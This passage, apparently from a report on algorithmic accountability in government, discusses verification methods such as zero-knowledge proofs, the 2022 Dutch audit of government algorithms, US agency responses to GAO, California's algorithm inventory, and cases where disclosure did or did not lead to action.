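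The checker also has to trust the company that made the processor. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for that trust by proving mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the model. Bicakci considers them far too computationally demanding for large language models at present. Proofs for small statistical formulas need much less computing, so they are more realistic.

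### Disclosure without the power to stop a system

An overseer may find serious problems and still have no power to halt the system. After the Dutch audit in 2022, the state secretary for digitalisation asked ministries to have their own IT and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms that had failed could responsibly stay in use. The officers' assessments satisfied her that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses from the police and the migration service particularly worrying, but the auditors could only urge the responsible minister to act.

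American auditors have the same difficulty. Homeland Security, for instance, rejected GAO's recommendation on testing changes to the National Risk Index. California's legislature receives the annual inventory, but a bill to stop state employees from basing decisions solely on an automated system died in May 2026, according to KPBS.

On this evidence, a critic could dismiss disclosure as a way for agencies to look accountable without changing what they do. The risk is greatest when a register only describes safeguards. If an agency reports "human review" and "ongoing monitoring" but no results, an overseer has almost nothing to object to.

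Disclosure can also give evidence to someone with the power to act. The Idaho plaintiffs needed the formula to show a judge what was wrong with it. The Dutch benefits office stopped using its own risk model in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law, and the required impact assessment had not adequately described the risks and safeguards. The assessment mattered because it carried a legal duty. Without the model, the office needed more staff to check claims.

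Outsiders can check even an inaccurate disclosure against other evidence and dispute it. When California reported having no high-risk systems, journalists could compare that report with public evidence that the state used COMPAS and the fraud detector. The next inventory listed COMPAS and a fraud detector, although it is uncertain how much the criticism contributed.

Someone must still check a tool after its formulas are published. OxRec's formulas were public, but its faults became known only when an inspectorate had the authority to examine the software and the staff to recalculate its scores.
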